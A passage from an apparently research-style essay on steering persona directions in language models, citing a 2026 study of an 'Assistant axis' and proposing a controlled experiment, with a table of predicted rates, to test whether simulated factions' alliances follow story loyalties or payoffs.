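A positive α strengthens the trait and a negative α weakens it, with no change to the prompt. Strong steering can make the model worse at unrelated tasks.

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar method to whole characters. The researchers recorded the internal activations of three open-weight models playing 275 roles and found that a main direction of variation ran from the helpful Assistant to more fantastical characters. Steering the models away from the Assistant made them more likely to identify as someone else, and steering them towards it made their behaviour more stable.

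With these methods, an experimenter could weaken the direction for Petra's character while leaving her prompt unchanged, then see whether her alliances follow the payoffs more closely. This would avoid the side effects of deleting her persona from the prompt. Nobody appears to have run this test on factions.

The earlier example of A and its old friend B shows what to look for. With the weights estimated there, the mixed model predicts these rates after the intervention:

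| Effect of weakening the direction | A picks B when B pays more | A picks B when C pays more |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 80% |
| Removes the story's weight only | 69% | 31% |
| Removes the payoffs' weight only | 90% | 90% |
| Removes both | 50% | 50% |

The second row would be good evidence that A had been acting out the friendship. The third would suggest that pursuing points was part of the character, as it might be for a schemer. The last row could simply mean that the intervention had damaged the model, so the experimenter should check that A can still work out which partner pays more. A random direction of the same size is a useful control. If it changes A's choices just as much, the result has nothing to do with personas.

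Even a clear result would leave some doubt about what the direction represents, because a direction found by contrasting loyal and disloyal characters might also encode the model's estimate of whether B can be trusted, which an agent following incentives would also need. If Marks and colleagues are right, weakening a character leaves the Assistant persona, whose agreeableness could keep A with B for a different reason. And if the model is simulating a whole story, a feud between two houses could continue even after every member's persona was weakened, because the feud would still be part of the plot.
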